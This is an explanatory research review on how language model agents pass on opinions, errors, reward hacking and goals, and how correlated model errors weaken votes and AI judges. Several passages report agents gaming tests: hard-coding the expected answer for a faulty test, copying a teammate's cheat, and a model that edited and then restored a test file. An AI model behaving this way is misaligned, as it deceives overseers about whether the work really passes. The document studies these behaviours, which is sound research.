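# How Language Model Agents Copy Each Other's Opinions, Errors and Goals

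## Language model agents and the ways they influence one another

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. A language model agent is a language model with a task and tools it can use over many steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". Organisations now run agents side by side, and *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) points out that Australian businesses' agents increasingly interact with those of their suppliers and customers. The agents read each other's messages, code and notes, and what one writes can change what the next one does. Opinions, mistakes, cheating and even objectives may spread this way.

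An agent runs in a simple loop, which the software developer Simon Willison describes on his weblog. The model requests an action, the surrounding program (the harness) executes it and returns the result, and the model continues from there. For example, a coding agent requests a file, and the harness adds the file's contents to the text the model reads. The model then requests a test run, and the loop repeats until the model stops.

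A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, including standing instructions, the user's request, opened files, tool results, incoming messages and its own earlier output. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while it works. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) concludes from this that only context, scaffolding (the harness and its set-up) and the underlying model distinguish one agent from another. Two copies of one model in the same harness therefore behave differently only because their contexts differ or because text generation involves chance. A message from another agent becomes part of the context. The harness usually labels who wrote what, but those labels are also text, which the model may or may not take into account.

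### Evidence, example, instruction

Suppose an agent reads a colleague's note that says "Closed the ticket without running the tests, no problems." The note is evidence that the ticket is closed and that nothing broke. It is also an example of how the agent's colleagues close tickets. If it were reworded slightly as "close tickets without running the tests", it would be an instruction.

Agents often cannot check facts themselves, so they rely on each other's reports as evidence. Anthropic tested how critically they treat these reports by having a listener agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using only the reports of four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful listener could have caught the liar through contradictions, but nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, the accuracy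 of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while the stronger Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Anthropic interprets this as evidence that its models can recognize that sources have their own interests but don't tend to act on this unless prompted.

Examples work because language models readily continue patterns in their context. Developers use this in few-shot prompting, which Anthropic still strongly advises, by putting a few good sample solutions before the real task. A teammate's finished work looks much like one of those samples, but nobody selected it for being good.

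For most applications, developers train and test models in settings where the whole job is to follow the instructions in a message. Some multi-agent systems deliberately rely on this. In one Anthropic experiment, one agent was the CEO and the others were told to take assignments from it. Even without such a hierarchy, an instruction from a peer resembles a legitimate order.

### Channels of influence

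Of the ways agents influence one another, a visible vote conveys the least information. In an experiment from *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026), the group pressure on a model could consist of just two lines reporting that Person 1 and Person 2 preferred a banana to an apple. A message in a multi-agent debate, where several models answer, read each other's answers and revise, conveys more because it gives reasons along with the conclusion.

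Agents that share their work pass even more information to one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents a common forum while they searched open-source software for security flaws, and asked them to review each other's findings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used a simpler shared record, a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had passed.

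Memory files can preserve an agent's opinions and bad habits after the session that produced them. A context window holds only so much text, so agents on long jobs write notes to a file and load them again later, a practice Anthropic recommends for keeping track of progress. Whichever agent opens the file next will have those notes in its context, even if it had no earlier contact with the agent that wrote them.

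Unlike the other kinds of influence, training changes a model's weights. When developers train one model on another model's outputs, the influence remains even when the context is empty, and deleting a message or file doesn't remove it.

### An answer, a method, a norm, a goal

An invented example helps distinguish the things that can pass from one agent to another. Two coding agents must each write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 1900 was not one, but the test file wrongly treats it as one. The agents' instructions are to report any faulty test and not to write code merely to satisfy a test. Agent A adds a line that returns "leap year" whenever the input is 1900, and every test passes. This is reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it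 instead of doing the task. The automatic checker writes "accepted" next to A's code in the shared record, which Agent B then opens.

B may adopt an answer and write in the documentation that 1900 was a leap year. It may adopt a method and, when an unrelated function has its own faulty test, add a line that checks for the test's input and returns the value the test requires. It may also adopt a norm. B could have thought of the trick unaided, but the word "accepted" indicates that the rule against it does not really apply, and B might now break that rule in a way A never demonstrated, such as by editing the test file. Finally, B may adopt the goal of getting every test to pass. It then pursues this goal over many steps, in parts of the project nobody assigned to it, and tries another approach whenever one fails. To count as goal contagion, B has to act on the objective, not just repeat A's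 words about passing tests.

If we only observe that B's leap-year function contains A's line, any of these could explain it. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary the record. Changing only the label tests the effect of the norm, while showing the code with no label or author leaves little besides the method to explain any copying. Vaid made both kinds of change and considers both permission and method plausible explanations.

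B may also have copied nothing from A, since an agent can arrive at the same trick by reading the same faulty test. *Truthgate* (2026), a study of coding agents on tasks with a contradictory test, counted 55 cheats and 305 runs without one. The agents read the test file, saw the contradiction and wrote a special case for it. The typical cheat came at the model's fourth turn, and 16 of the 55 were already in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any test. In three edits, a Claude Sonnet model went further and altered the test file itself, ran the tests and then restored the original.

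### The test for contagion

An agent is exposed to another agent when its context contains the other's answer, message, code or notes. Researchers can measure the effect of exposure by running the same model on the same task with and without it, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how often the behaviour being studied occurs. If p₁ is the rate with exposure and p₀ the rate without, the effect is p₁ − p₀. Contagion has occurred if this difference is positive and larger than chance would produce. A high p₁ alone does not show contagion, because p₀ might be just as high.

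Language models suit this test better than people do, because a researcher can start the same model a thousand times from an identical state. People remember questions they have already judged, so psychologists have to compare different people.

It is difficult to vary an agent's exposure to other agents without changing anything else. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 33% in the first round of teamwork, when the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, rather than to teamwork itself. A tighter comparison shows agents a teammate's work in both conditions and varies whether that work is dishonest or honest. The cheating rates in this comparison were 94% and 4%, respectively.

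For opinions and answers the corresponding test is a question-and-answer exercise. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, first put each question to a model by itself, then put it again after six other agents had given the same wrong answer. Their conformity rate takes the questions the model got right alone and asks what share of them it gets wrong in company:

conformity rate = (right alone and wrong with peers) / (right alone)

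Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right by itself. When shown its peers' wrong answers, it gets 24 of those 80 wrong and 4 of the other 20 right. The conformity rate is 24/80, or 30%, while accuracy drops by 20 points, from 80% to 60%. Models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so some of the 24 losses could have happened without peers, but the conformity rate includes them all. The drop in accuracy is less sensitive to this variation because random changes produce gains as well as losses.

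### Asch's experiments with people

Weng and colleagues modelled their more elaborate set-ups on experiments from the 1950s. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) placed a student in a classroom group, usually facing a majority of seven to nine, for an apparent eyesight test. Everyone called out in turn which of three lines matched a standard line. The student, who was the only real subject, spoke next to last, and the others had rehearsed their answers. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all chose the same wrong line, an obvious error of ¾ to 1¾ inches.

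In those 12 rounds, 36.8% of the 123 subjects' answers were wrong, compared with 0.7% for 37 students who wrote down their judgements on their own. This again compares answers with and without exposure, but here the two groups are made up of different people.

People vary a great deal, though. Of the 123 subjects, 24% never gave a wrong answer, 27% did so eight times or more, and only six went along with the majority every time. The Psychologist reports a review of 20 textbooks, none of which mentioned that 95% of the subjects had defied the majority at least once. Asch stressed that most answers were correct. He also distrusted explanations that appealed to "conformity", which he called "a restatement, in the guise of an explanation" of what one had observed.

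### Following others to be right, or to fit in

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) proposed a distinction between informational and normative influence that most later work uses. Informational influence is accepting what another person says as evidence about reality. Normative influence is conforming to others' expectations when doing so brings approval or solidarity and failing to do so brings the opposite. For example, someone who changes an estimate after reading a trusted measuring instrument is under informational influence, because there is hardly anyone whose approval they could gain by changing it.

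They reran Asch's task with 101 students and two series of lines, which gave each student 24 chances to follow a wrong majority. Face to face, the average student did so 7.08 times. Behind partitions, answering by push button, the average was 5.92, so removing most of the social pressure removed only a modest part of the effect. Some students had not understood that their answers were anonymous, which probably shrank the difference. Telling the partitioned students that they formed a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets raised the average to 12.47, even though the prize was for accuracy. Seven of the fifteen students in that condition said they felt an obligation to the others. Having students write down their own judgement beforehand cut the anonymous average from 5.92 to 1.37.

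Bito and colleagues tried to make the same distinction for models, using a vote on which fruit to display in a room. In the prompt, they told each model that it privately preferred one fruit and that others preferred the other. They then described the ballot as either named or secret, changing only that sentence. Four of six models went along with the others more often when the ballot was named, a difference they call normative conformity.

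The experiment shows that a sentence about visibility changes votes, but it is much less clear that the model wants to be accepted. The colleagues do not exist. The model's training text is full of people who go along with the group when others are watching, and a model that merely continues the scene in a human way would cast the same votes. Bito and colleagues also looked inside one model, a version of Llama. In roughly the first 25 layers, the "named ballot" sentence shifted its internal state in a different direction from a sentence saying that the others had better information. But two sentences with different meanings would presumably do that whatever the motive.

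Asking a model why it changed its vote does not settle whether the influence was informational or normative either. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) notes that when GPT-4 cites "Bayesian reasoning" as its motive, it may only be echoing scientific prose from its training. The study instead estimates motives from decisions. Nine models each received one private clue and the verdicts of one to three advisers, all equally reliable. If each source is right two times in three, each one doubles the odds of the answer it supports, so starting from even odds, a clue and one agreeing adviser make the odds 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. A model that updates this way gives every source a weight of 1. The models' choices and confidence mostly followed the strength of the evidence, which suggests informational influence. But when each source was right only 55% of the time, the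 models gave the advisers' verdicts a weight above 1.55 and the private clue a weight of 0.81, a pattern the study calls "normative-like".

That phrase is careful and should probably stay in quotation marks. Overrating advisers is a mistake in weighing evidence, and it can happen without any wish for approval. The study's design is also a problem, because the 55% condition was always a legal case, while the more reliable sources appeared in medical and investment cases. The subject matter could therefore account for some of the shift.

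### Training for approval

One proposed cause of models' agreeableness is the last stage of their training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, people compare its answers, and developers train it further to give the kind of answer those people prefer. If people like hearing their own views confirmed, the model learns to confirm them. Vaid cites research that attributes models' tendency to agree with users to this training, and suggests that a group's approval may affect agents similarly. The corresponding habit, sycophancy between agents, is agreeing with another agent's view only because that agent holds it.

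The idea that models learn to agree with users and carry this tendency over to other agents is a hypothesis. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* summarises an earlier replication of Asch's design that gives it some support. In that replication, models conformed more when they were unsure of their first answer, especially if they had additional training to follow instructions. But such training also makes a model more responsive to whatever is in its context, so a general readiness to take direction would explain the result about as well as a learned tendency to agree.

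## When agents agree without copying

Two agents can give the same answer even if neither has seen the other's output. They may be copies of one model, or different models trained on much the same text. Such similarity is the main alternative explanation when agents appear to copy each other.

### Copies of one model

Anthropic described several cases in August 2026. Thirty agents built on one model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". They had little to copy when they started, although an agent slightly behind the rest might have seen an existing branch. In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". The shared title is stronger evidence of agreement without copying, because agents in one run presumably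 had no contact with those in another.

Anthropic's agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does worse if all defect. The agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which lowered their total rewards. Anthropic attributes such results to agents being "low variance", meaning they act alike where people would differ. But the agents could talk to each other, so the strategy could also have spread through their messages.

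Two copies with the same context draw their output from the same probabilities. If the options have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the chance that two copies choose the same option is

agreement rate = q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + …

A branch name with a probability of 0.6 would therefore turn up in both copies' work 36% of the time.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this rate for 16 models and for people. They asked each player for an answer such as a letter of the alphabet or a city, and partners could not communicate. When any valid answer was acceptable, copies of every model agreed more often than pairs of people did. When the instructions rewarded matching answers, copies agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. When the instructions rewarded different answers, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Pairs of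 different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

Differing should be the easier task, since two players who each pick one of 26 letters at random will choose the same letter only once in 26 tries on average. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they needed an obscure answer, but a copy that reasons the same way may well choose the same one. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is, reduced agreement but did not close the gap between models and people.

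The jump in agreement when agents are rewarded for matching also shows that they can coordinate without exchanging messages, by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models it focused on agreed more than people did when simply asked to pick. When asked to coordinate, they did clearly worse than people on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. When one model deliberated at length, it often ended up choosing the first option in a shuffled list. Two agents that see the list in the same order could easily agree for that reason alone.

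### Models from different companies

Using models from different companies removes less of this similarity than you might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. Good models agree on most questions because they are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On the leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average pair did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

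Pairs of models from the same company agreed more, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models, but the figure is hard to explain without some connection.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are nearly right and two well-informed people would tend to choose the same ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

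Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for accuracy on all questions, including those the models get right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how much two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. The measure also uses the probabilities a model gives to each option, so a slight preference counts less than a strong one. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum.

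One study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to account for the trend. But the study's similarity formula assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly, so models that pick the same tempting wrong option count as more similar even if they are unrelated.

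Similarity of this kind can look like deference when one model grades another, because a judge will approve a mistake that it shares. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

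Kim and colleagues simulated a job market to study how shared judgements affect applicants when the decision-makers never interact. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random and unrelated. Some of this difference may be due to applicants who were poor candidates for every firm.

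### Similar stories and metaphors

Open-ended writing has no wrong answers to count, so researchers have to compare the texts. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers scored how closely these lists matched. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

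Randomly paired answers had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used responses shared by Jiang's team. They paired answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the original score reflects the shared topic. The original same-request pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, which leaves a smaller effect.

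In new answers from 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors about time mentioned a river. That is a narrow range, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a human sample, so we don't know whether models do it more often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The evidence that models are more uniform than people is therefore stronger for Ballestero's letters and cities, because people answered the same questions as the models.

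Nobody has established why models from different companies converge. Jiang and colleagues suggest the cause could be shared training data or training on text that other models wrote. Training on other models' text would be an influence between models, but it would have happened before the agents started work.

### How much a unanimous vote is worth

A vote among several agents is useful because their separate mistakes tend to cancel out. Correlated errors, which coincide more often than independent ones would, weaken this effect. The usual measure is ρ (rho), the correlation between two agents' scores, averaged over all pairs, where an agent scores 1 on each question it gets wrong and 0 on each it gets right. A ρ of 0 means that one agent's mistakes don't help predict another's, and a ρ of 1 means that the agents get exactly the same questions wrong.

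Suppose two agents each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. They would both be wrong on about 4 questions if their errors were independent, and on about 12 if their errors had a correlation of ρ = 0.5.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula from survey statistics to convert n agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

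The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each agent's score has variance σ², the average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between the scores multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number is the number of independent agents whose average score would have the same variance.

With ρ = 0.5, nine agents count as 9/5, or 1.8, and a hundred count as 100/50.5, or just under 2. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so similar agents never count as more than two, no matter how many there are.

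In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average ρ was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

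Across three datasets, Kohli estimates that panels of people count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes and the models as 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison favours people because their own majority defined the correct answer, so they could rarely all be wrong together.

More capable models aren't necessarily more independent. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two styles of prompt, had a ρ of 0.21 and counted as 3.5. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the difference, since accurate models would all be marked wrong on the same mislabelled questions. Randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed ρ for the ten small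 judges, but that is weak evidence about models that make so few mistakes.

Language models also make similar errors when forecasting. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

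Hard questions would lead even unrelated models to make errors on the same items. Kohli tested this by simulating independent voters who did worse on items that people disagreed about. In the main dataset, difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the accuracy gap between the real panel and independent voters. The true share could be larger, because human disagreement may not reveal questions that are hard only for language models.

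The effective number is also easy to misinterpret because it measures independence, not accuracy. On one set of 400 comparisons, the ten small judges had a higher effective number than the three frontier models, but their majority vote was right only 60% of the time, compared with 93% for the frontier models.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that an average over pairs also cannot show how often all the agents fail together. Take three agents that are each wrong on half of all questions, with ρ = 0 for every pair. They might all be wrong together on an eighth of the questions, as with three coin tosses, but with the same pairwise figures they could also all be wrong together on none of the questions or on a quarter of them. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical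 model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

### The same error, after reading

Suppose Agent B reads Agent A's work and then makes the same error. To test for contagion, we need to know B's error rate on the same task when it hasn't read A's work.

The baseline for measuring copying should be B's error rate, without contact, on the questions A gets wrong. In the example with ρ = 0.5, each agent is wrong on 20 of 100 questions and both are wrong on 12, so this baseline is 60%. If B's error rate on the questions A gets wrong is 66% when it can read A's answers, and the agents always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, copying adds 6 percentage points. Comparing 66% with B's overall error rate of 20% would wrongly attribute 46 points to copying.

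For a single incident, an investigator can run this test by restarting B many times from the moment before it opened A's file, with and without the file. The instructions must stay the same across runs because, as Ballestero and colleagues found, a reward for matching raises agreement even without contact. If B makes the error in 66% of runs with the file and 60% without it, then reading the file caused about 6 of every 66 errors in the runs with it, or 9%, assuming the file never prevents the error. If the rates are 40% and 2%, the share is 95%, though the original incident could look the same in both cases.

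A third set of runs, using A's file with only the error corrected, tests whether the error itself made the difference. Suppose B goes wrong in 25% of these runs. B's error rate is then 41 percentage points higher with the faulty file than with the corrected one, but only 6 points higher than with no file. Most of the 41-point gap therefore comes from the corrected file helping B rather than the faulty one misleading it.

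Even without reruns, a log can rule out copying if it shows that B made the error before opening the file. An odd detail in both agents' work can be good evidence of copying, but only if the model rarely produces it by itself. "mvp-game-loop" might look like such a detail to someone who saw it in only two agents' work.

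## Conformity to a majority of other agents

Researchers can separate copying from similarity by writing the other agents' answers themselves. The peers are then only text in the model's context, so they can't share its blind spots. Weng and colleagues scripted the peers this way in BenchForm, the benchmark behind the conformity rate defined earlier, and most later studies of majorities do the same.

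### BenchForm

BenchForm contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions on logic and on understanding language. One model, the subject agent, answers them under five protocols:

- **Raw:** the model answers alone.
- **Correct Guidance:** six scripted peers first give the right answer.
- **Wrong Guidance:** the six peers first agree on a wrong answer.
- **Trust:** the peers answer up to five earlier questions correctly, then agree on a wrong answer to the question that counts.
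- **Doubt:** the peers answer the earlier questions wrongly, then agree on the right answer to the question that counts.

Nobody tells the model which of the peers' earlier answers were right, so it has to judge their record itself. Besides the conformity rate, Weng and colleagues calculate an independence rate. Of the questions the model gets right alone, this is the share it also gets right under both Trust and Doubt. If it gets 80 questions right alone and 48 of those right under both protocols, its independence rate is 60%.

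Newer models have overtaken all eleven that Weng and colleagues tested, so these scores are out of date. GPT-4o gave up 24.4% of its correct answers under Wrong Guidance and 37.9% under Trust. The largest models of five series gave up an average of 23.5% under Wrong Guidance, 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt.

The Doubt figure is hard to call conformity because the peers' final answer is right in that protocol, so a model that abandons its own right answer disagrees with all six of them. Weng and colleagues conclude that models learn to distrust their peers more readily than to trust them. The peers' earlier wrong answers may also have worked as bad examples, which would involve no judgement about the peers.

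Llama3-70B became easier to mislead after more rounds with accurate peers. Under Trust, its conformity rate rose from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five. Some of that rise is reasonable, because peers that have been right five times deserve more weight than those that have been right once.

The size of the majority mattered more than the number of earlier questions the agents had answered together. Llama3-70B's conformity rate under Doubt fell from 69.9% when all six peers agreed to 32.6% when only three did. Under Trust, however, Qwen2-72B's rate rose from about 30% to 39.9% when one of the six peers gave the right answer. Weng and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter can strengthen conformity. But they created the dissenter by having it answer the earlier questions wrongly, so the only peer with the right answer also had the worst record. The peers' records were therefore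 a good reason to side with the other five.

### What one ally changes

People are much less likely to follow a wrong majority when they have one ally. In a 1951 experiment by Asch, subjects followed the majority about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, looked for the same drop in twelve models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw the multiple-choice answers of seven scripted participants before giving its own. The researchers used only questions the model had answered correctly alone, and counted only switches to the majority's wrong answer.

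The table shows how often the models conformed as more of the seven peers gave the right answer.

| Wrong and right peers | Up to 4 billion weights | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 6 and 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 and 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 4 and 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 3 and 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The large models improved slightly with the first ally and kept improving with each additional one. The small and medium models conformed a little more with one ally than with none, and gave up the wrong answer only when nearly as many agents opposed it as supported it. The smallest group had only two models, so its exact percentages mean little.

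One ally changes a vote of 7 to 0 into 6 to 1, which is still a large majority, so a model that only counts votes should barely react. People react far more than the count warrants, perhaps because having company makes it easier to disagree. The large models also had less room to improve. They conformed 6.0% of the time with one ally, about as rarely as Asch's subjects did in the same situation.

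In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) found that allies had more influence. They showed a coloured square to models that can read images and asked which of two other squares matched it. When all the scripted participants were wrong, most models' chance of error kept rising as the group grew to ten, and for some it approached certainty. In people, conformity usually levels off after three or four participants. For Qwen2.5 32B, the model they studied most closely, one correct answer in every five greatly reduced conformity, and an even split almost eliminated it.

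### Peers of the model's own kind

Soffer and colleagues also tested whether it matters who is in the majority. They told each model which group it belonged to and put a group label next to every peer's answer. The two groups were either arbitrary (Blue and Green), AI assistants and humans, or the model's own family and GPT models.

With unlabelled peers, the models conformed 13.3% of the time. Averaged over the three kinds of group, the rate was 16.7% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and 7.6% when it came from the other group. Models resisted outsiders most when the groups were meaningless colours, conforming only 4.2% of the time. Human majorities were an exception to this resistance, since models told that they were AI assistants followed them 11.8% of the time, which is not clearly different from the 13.3% for unlabelled peers. These models followed other AI assistants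 17.4% of the time.

The effect of an ally, a single agent that gave the right answer, also depended on its group label. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, an ally from outside that group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. When the majority were outsiders, an ally from the model's own group lowered conformity from 7.6% to 5.2%. An ally from the same group as the majority made no clear difference.

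Claims of trustworthiness had a stronger effect than group membership. When the prompt described the model and the wrong majority as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited", conformity rose to 23.5%, and to 35.8% if the one correct peer lacked that credential. Nothing in the prompt supported the credential, so an agent could gain the same influence by lying about itself. Asking the models to reason before answering cut conformity to unlabelled peers by half, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group labels.

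Bellina and colleagues confirm that an arbitrary group label can increase conformity. Unlike Soffer, however, they found that models followed "chatbots" less than neutral "participants", and followed scientists and judges more. Soffer's prompts told the model that it was an AI assistant like some of its peers. Without such a sentence, a model may take "chatbot" to mean an unreliable source. A preference for AI peers therefore seems to depend on how the prompt introduces them.

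### Model size, difficulty and confidence

*Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2026) tests models with KAIROS, a simulated quiz in which the model has a scripted history with its peers. It identifies model size as a primary influence on how well models resist peer pressure. In an early version of the study, *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025), a Qwen model with 14 billion weights kept 74% of its right answers after contact with peers, compared with 67% for one with 3 billion. The larger of two Llama models kept 68%, compared with 64% for the smaller.

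Bellina and colleagues put less emphasis on size. Their larger models resisted better on easy images but remained vulnerable near the limit of their ability. Soffer's data suggest how both findings can be true. Larger models solved far more of the questions when answering alone, and each model conformed most on the tasks that the other models found hardest. Size would then help mainly because larger models find more questions easy. Across Soffer's twelve models, the direct correlation between size and conformity was −0.47, which could be due to chance in such a small sample. None of these studies included a current frontier model, so they can't show how easy a question has to be before such a model ignores its peers.

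The evidence on difficulty is more consistent, and suggests that models conform more on harder tasks. Bellina and colleagues made the colour task harder by bringing the two colours closer together, using only images that the model matched correctly when alone. For Qwen2.5 32B, the correlation between difficulty and conformity was 0.97. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.777 between models' accuracy on a task and their conformity. In that study, models with additional training to follow instructions conformed less than models without it, which counts against the idea that such training causes conformity.

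The role of a model's own confidence is less clear. Bellina and colleagues found no consistent effect once they accounted for difficulty. They measured confidence by the raw score a model gave the correct option, but the probability it assigns to that option depends on the gap between the two options' scores. They had also discarded every image on which the model was not practically certain, which left little variation in confidence to produce an effect. According to Soffer and colleagues, earlier work found more conformity when a model's initial confidence was low.

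In KAIROS, Qwen-14B's resistance to one kind of opposition from peers fell from 73.6% to 51.2% as the scripted history made the peers more trusted, but its confidence stayed fairly constant. Models differ in how often they admit being influenced. When Weng and colleagues asked models about answers they had changed, Llama3-70B admitted following the others in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260.

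### When following the majority is a mistake

An agent that never yielded to its peers would ignore useful evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, equally likely at the start. If an agent that is right 70% of the time on such questions concludes A, the odds in favor of A become 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1.

Three peers then answer B. Each is also right 70% of the time, and they reached their answers independently. Each answer multiplies the odds of B by 0.7/0.3, while the agent's own conclusion divides them by the same amount:

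odds of B = (0.7/0.3)³ / (0.7/0.3) = (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4

The probability of B is 5.4/6.4, or 84%, so the agent should switch to B. It should keep its own answer only if it is right more than 92.7% of the time on questions like this one.

Now suppose that the second and third peers copied the first. There is only one independent answer in favour of B, and it exactly cancels the agent's own:

odds of B = (0.7/0.3) / (0.7/0.3) = 1

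A and B are equally likely, so the agent has no reason to switch, and even a weak additional reason for A should lead it to choose A. Three identical models misled by the same document would provide little more evidence than these copies.

An agent often doesn't know whether its peers are independent. If there is a 50% chance that all three answers come from a single source, B's probability is 58%. Even a 10% chance lowers it from 84% to 75%, because a shared source would easily explain why all three agree.

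If a harder question reduces every agent's reliability from 70% to 60%, the agreement of three independent peers makes B only 69% likely to be correct, instead of 84%. Agents should therefore trust a majority less on questions that are harder for everybody. The models in these experiments follow the majority more on harder questions, which is justified only if there is reason to think those questions are easier for their peers than for them.

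Some experiments also compare how often a majority misleads models with how often it corrects them. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 2,500 questions, then showed them answers from six scripted peers and asked again. The models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six were right.

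The 11-point gap between 62.9% and 51.5% is a fairer guide than the larger difference Qu and colleagues emphasise, though it still compares easier questions with harder ones. They report that, compared with a mixed group, a wrong majority increased harmful changes by 47 points, whereas a right majority increased helpful changes by only 19. But three of the six peers in the mixed group gave the right answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer was already the most common, so making the group unanimously right changed the evidence much less than making it unanimously wrong.

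These rates imply that a majority has to be quite accurate before models like these benefit from seeing it. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* expresses the effect on accuracy as a balance of gains and losses:

change in accuracy = (share wrong alone × share of those corrected) − (share right alone × share of those lost)

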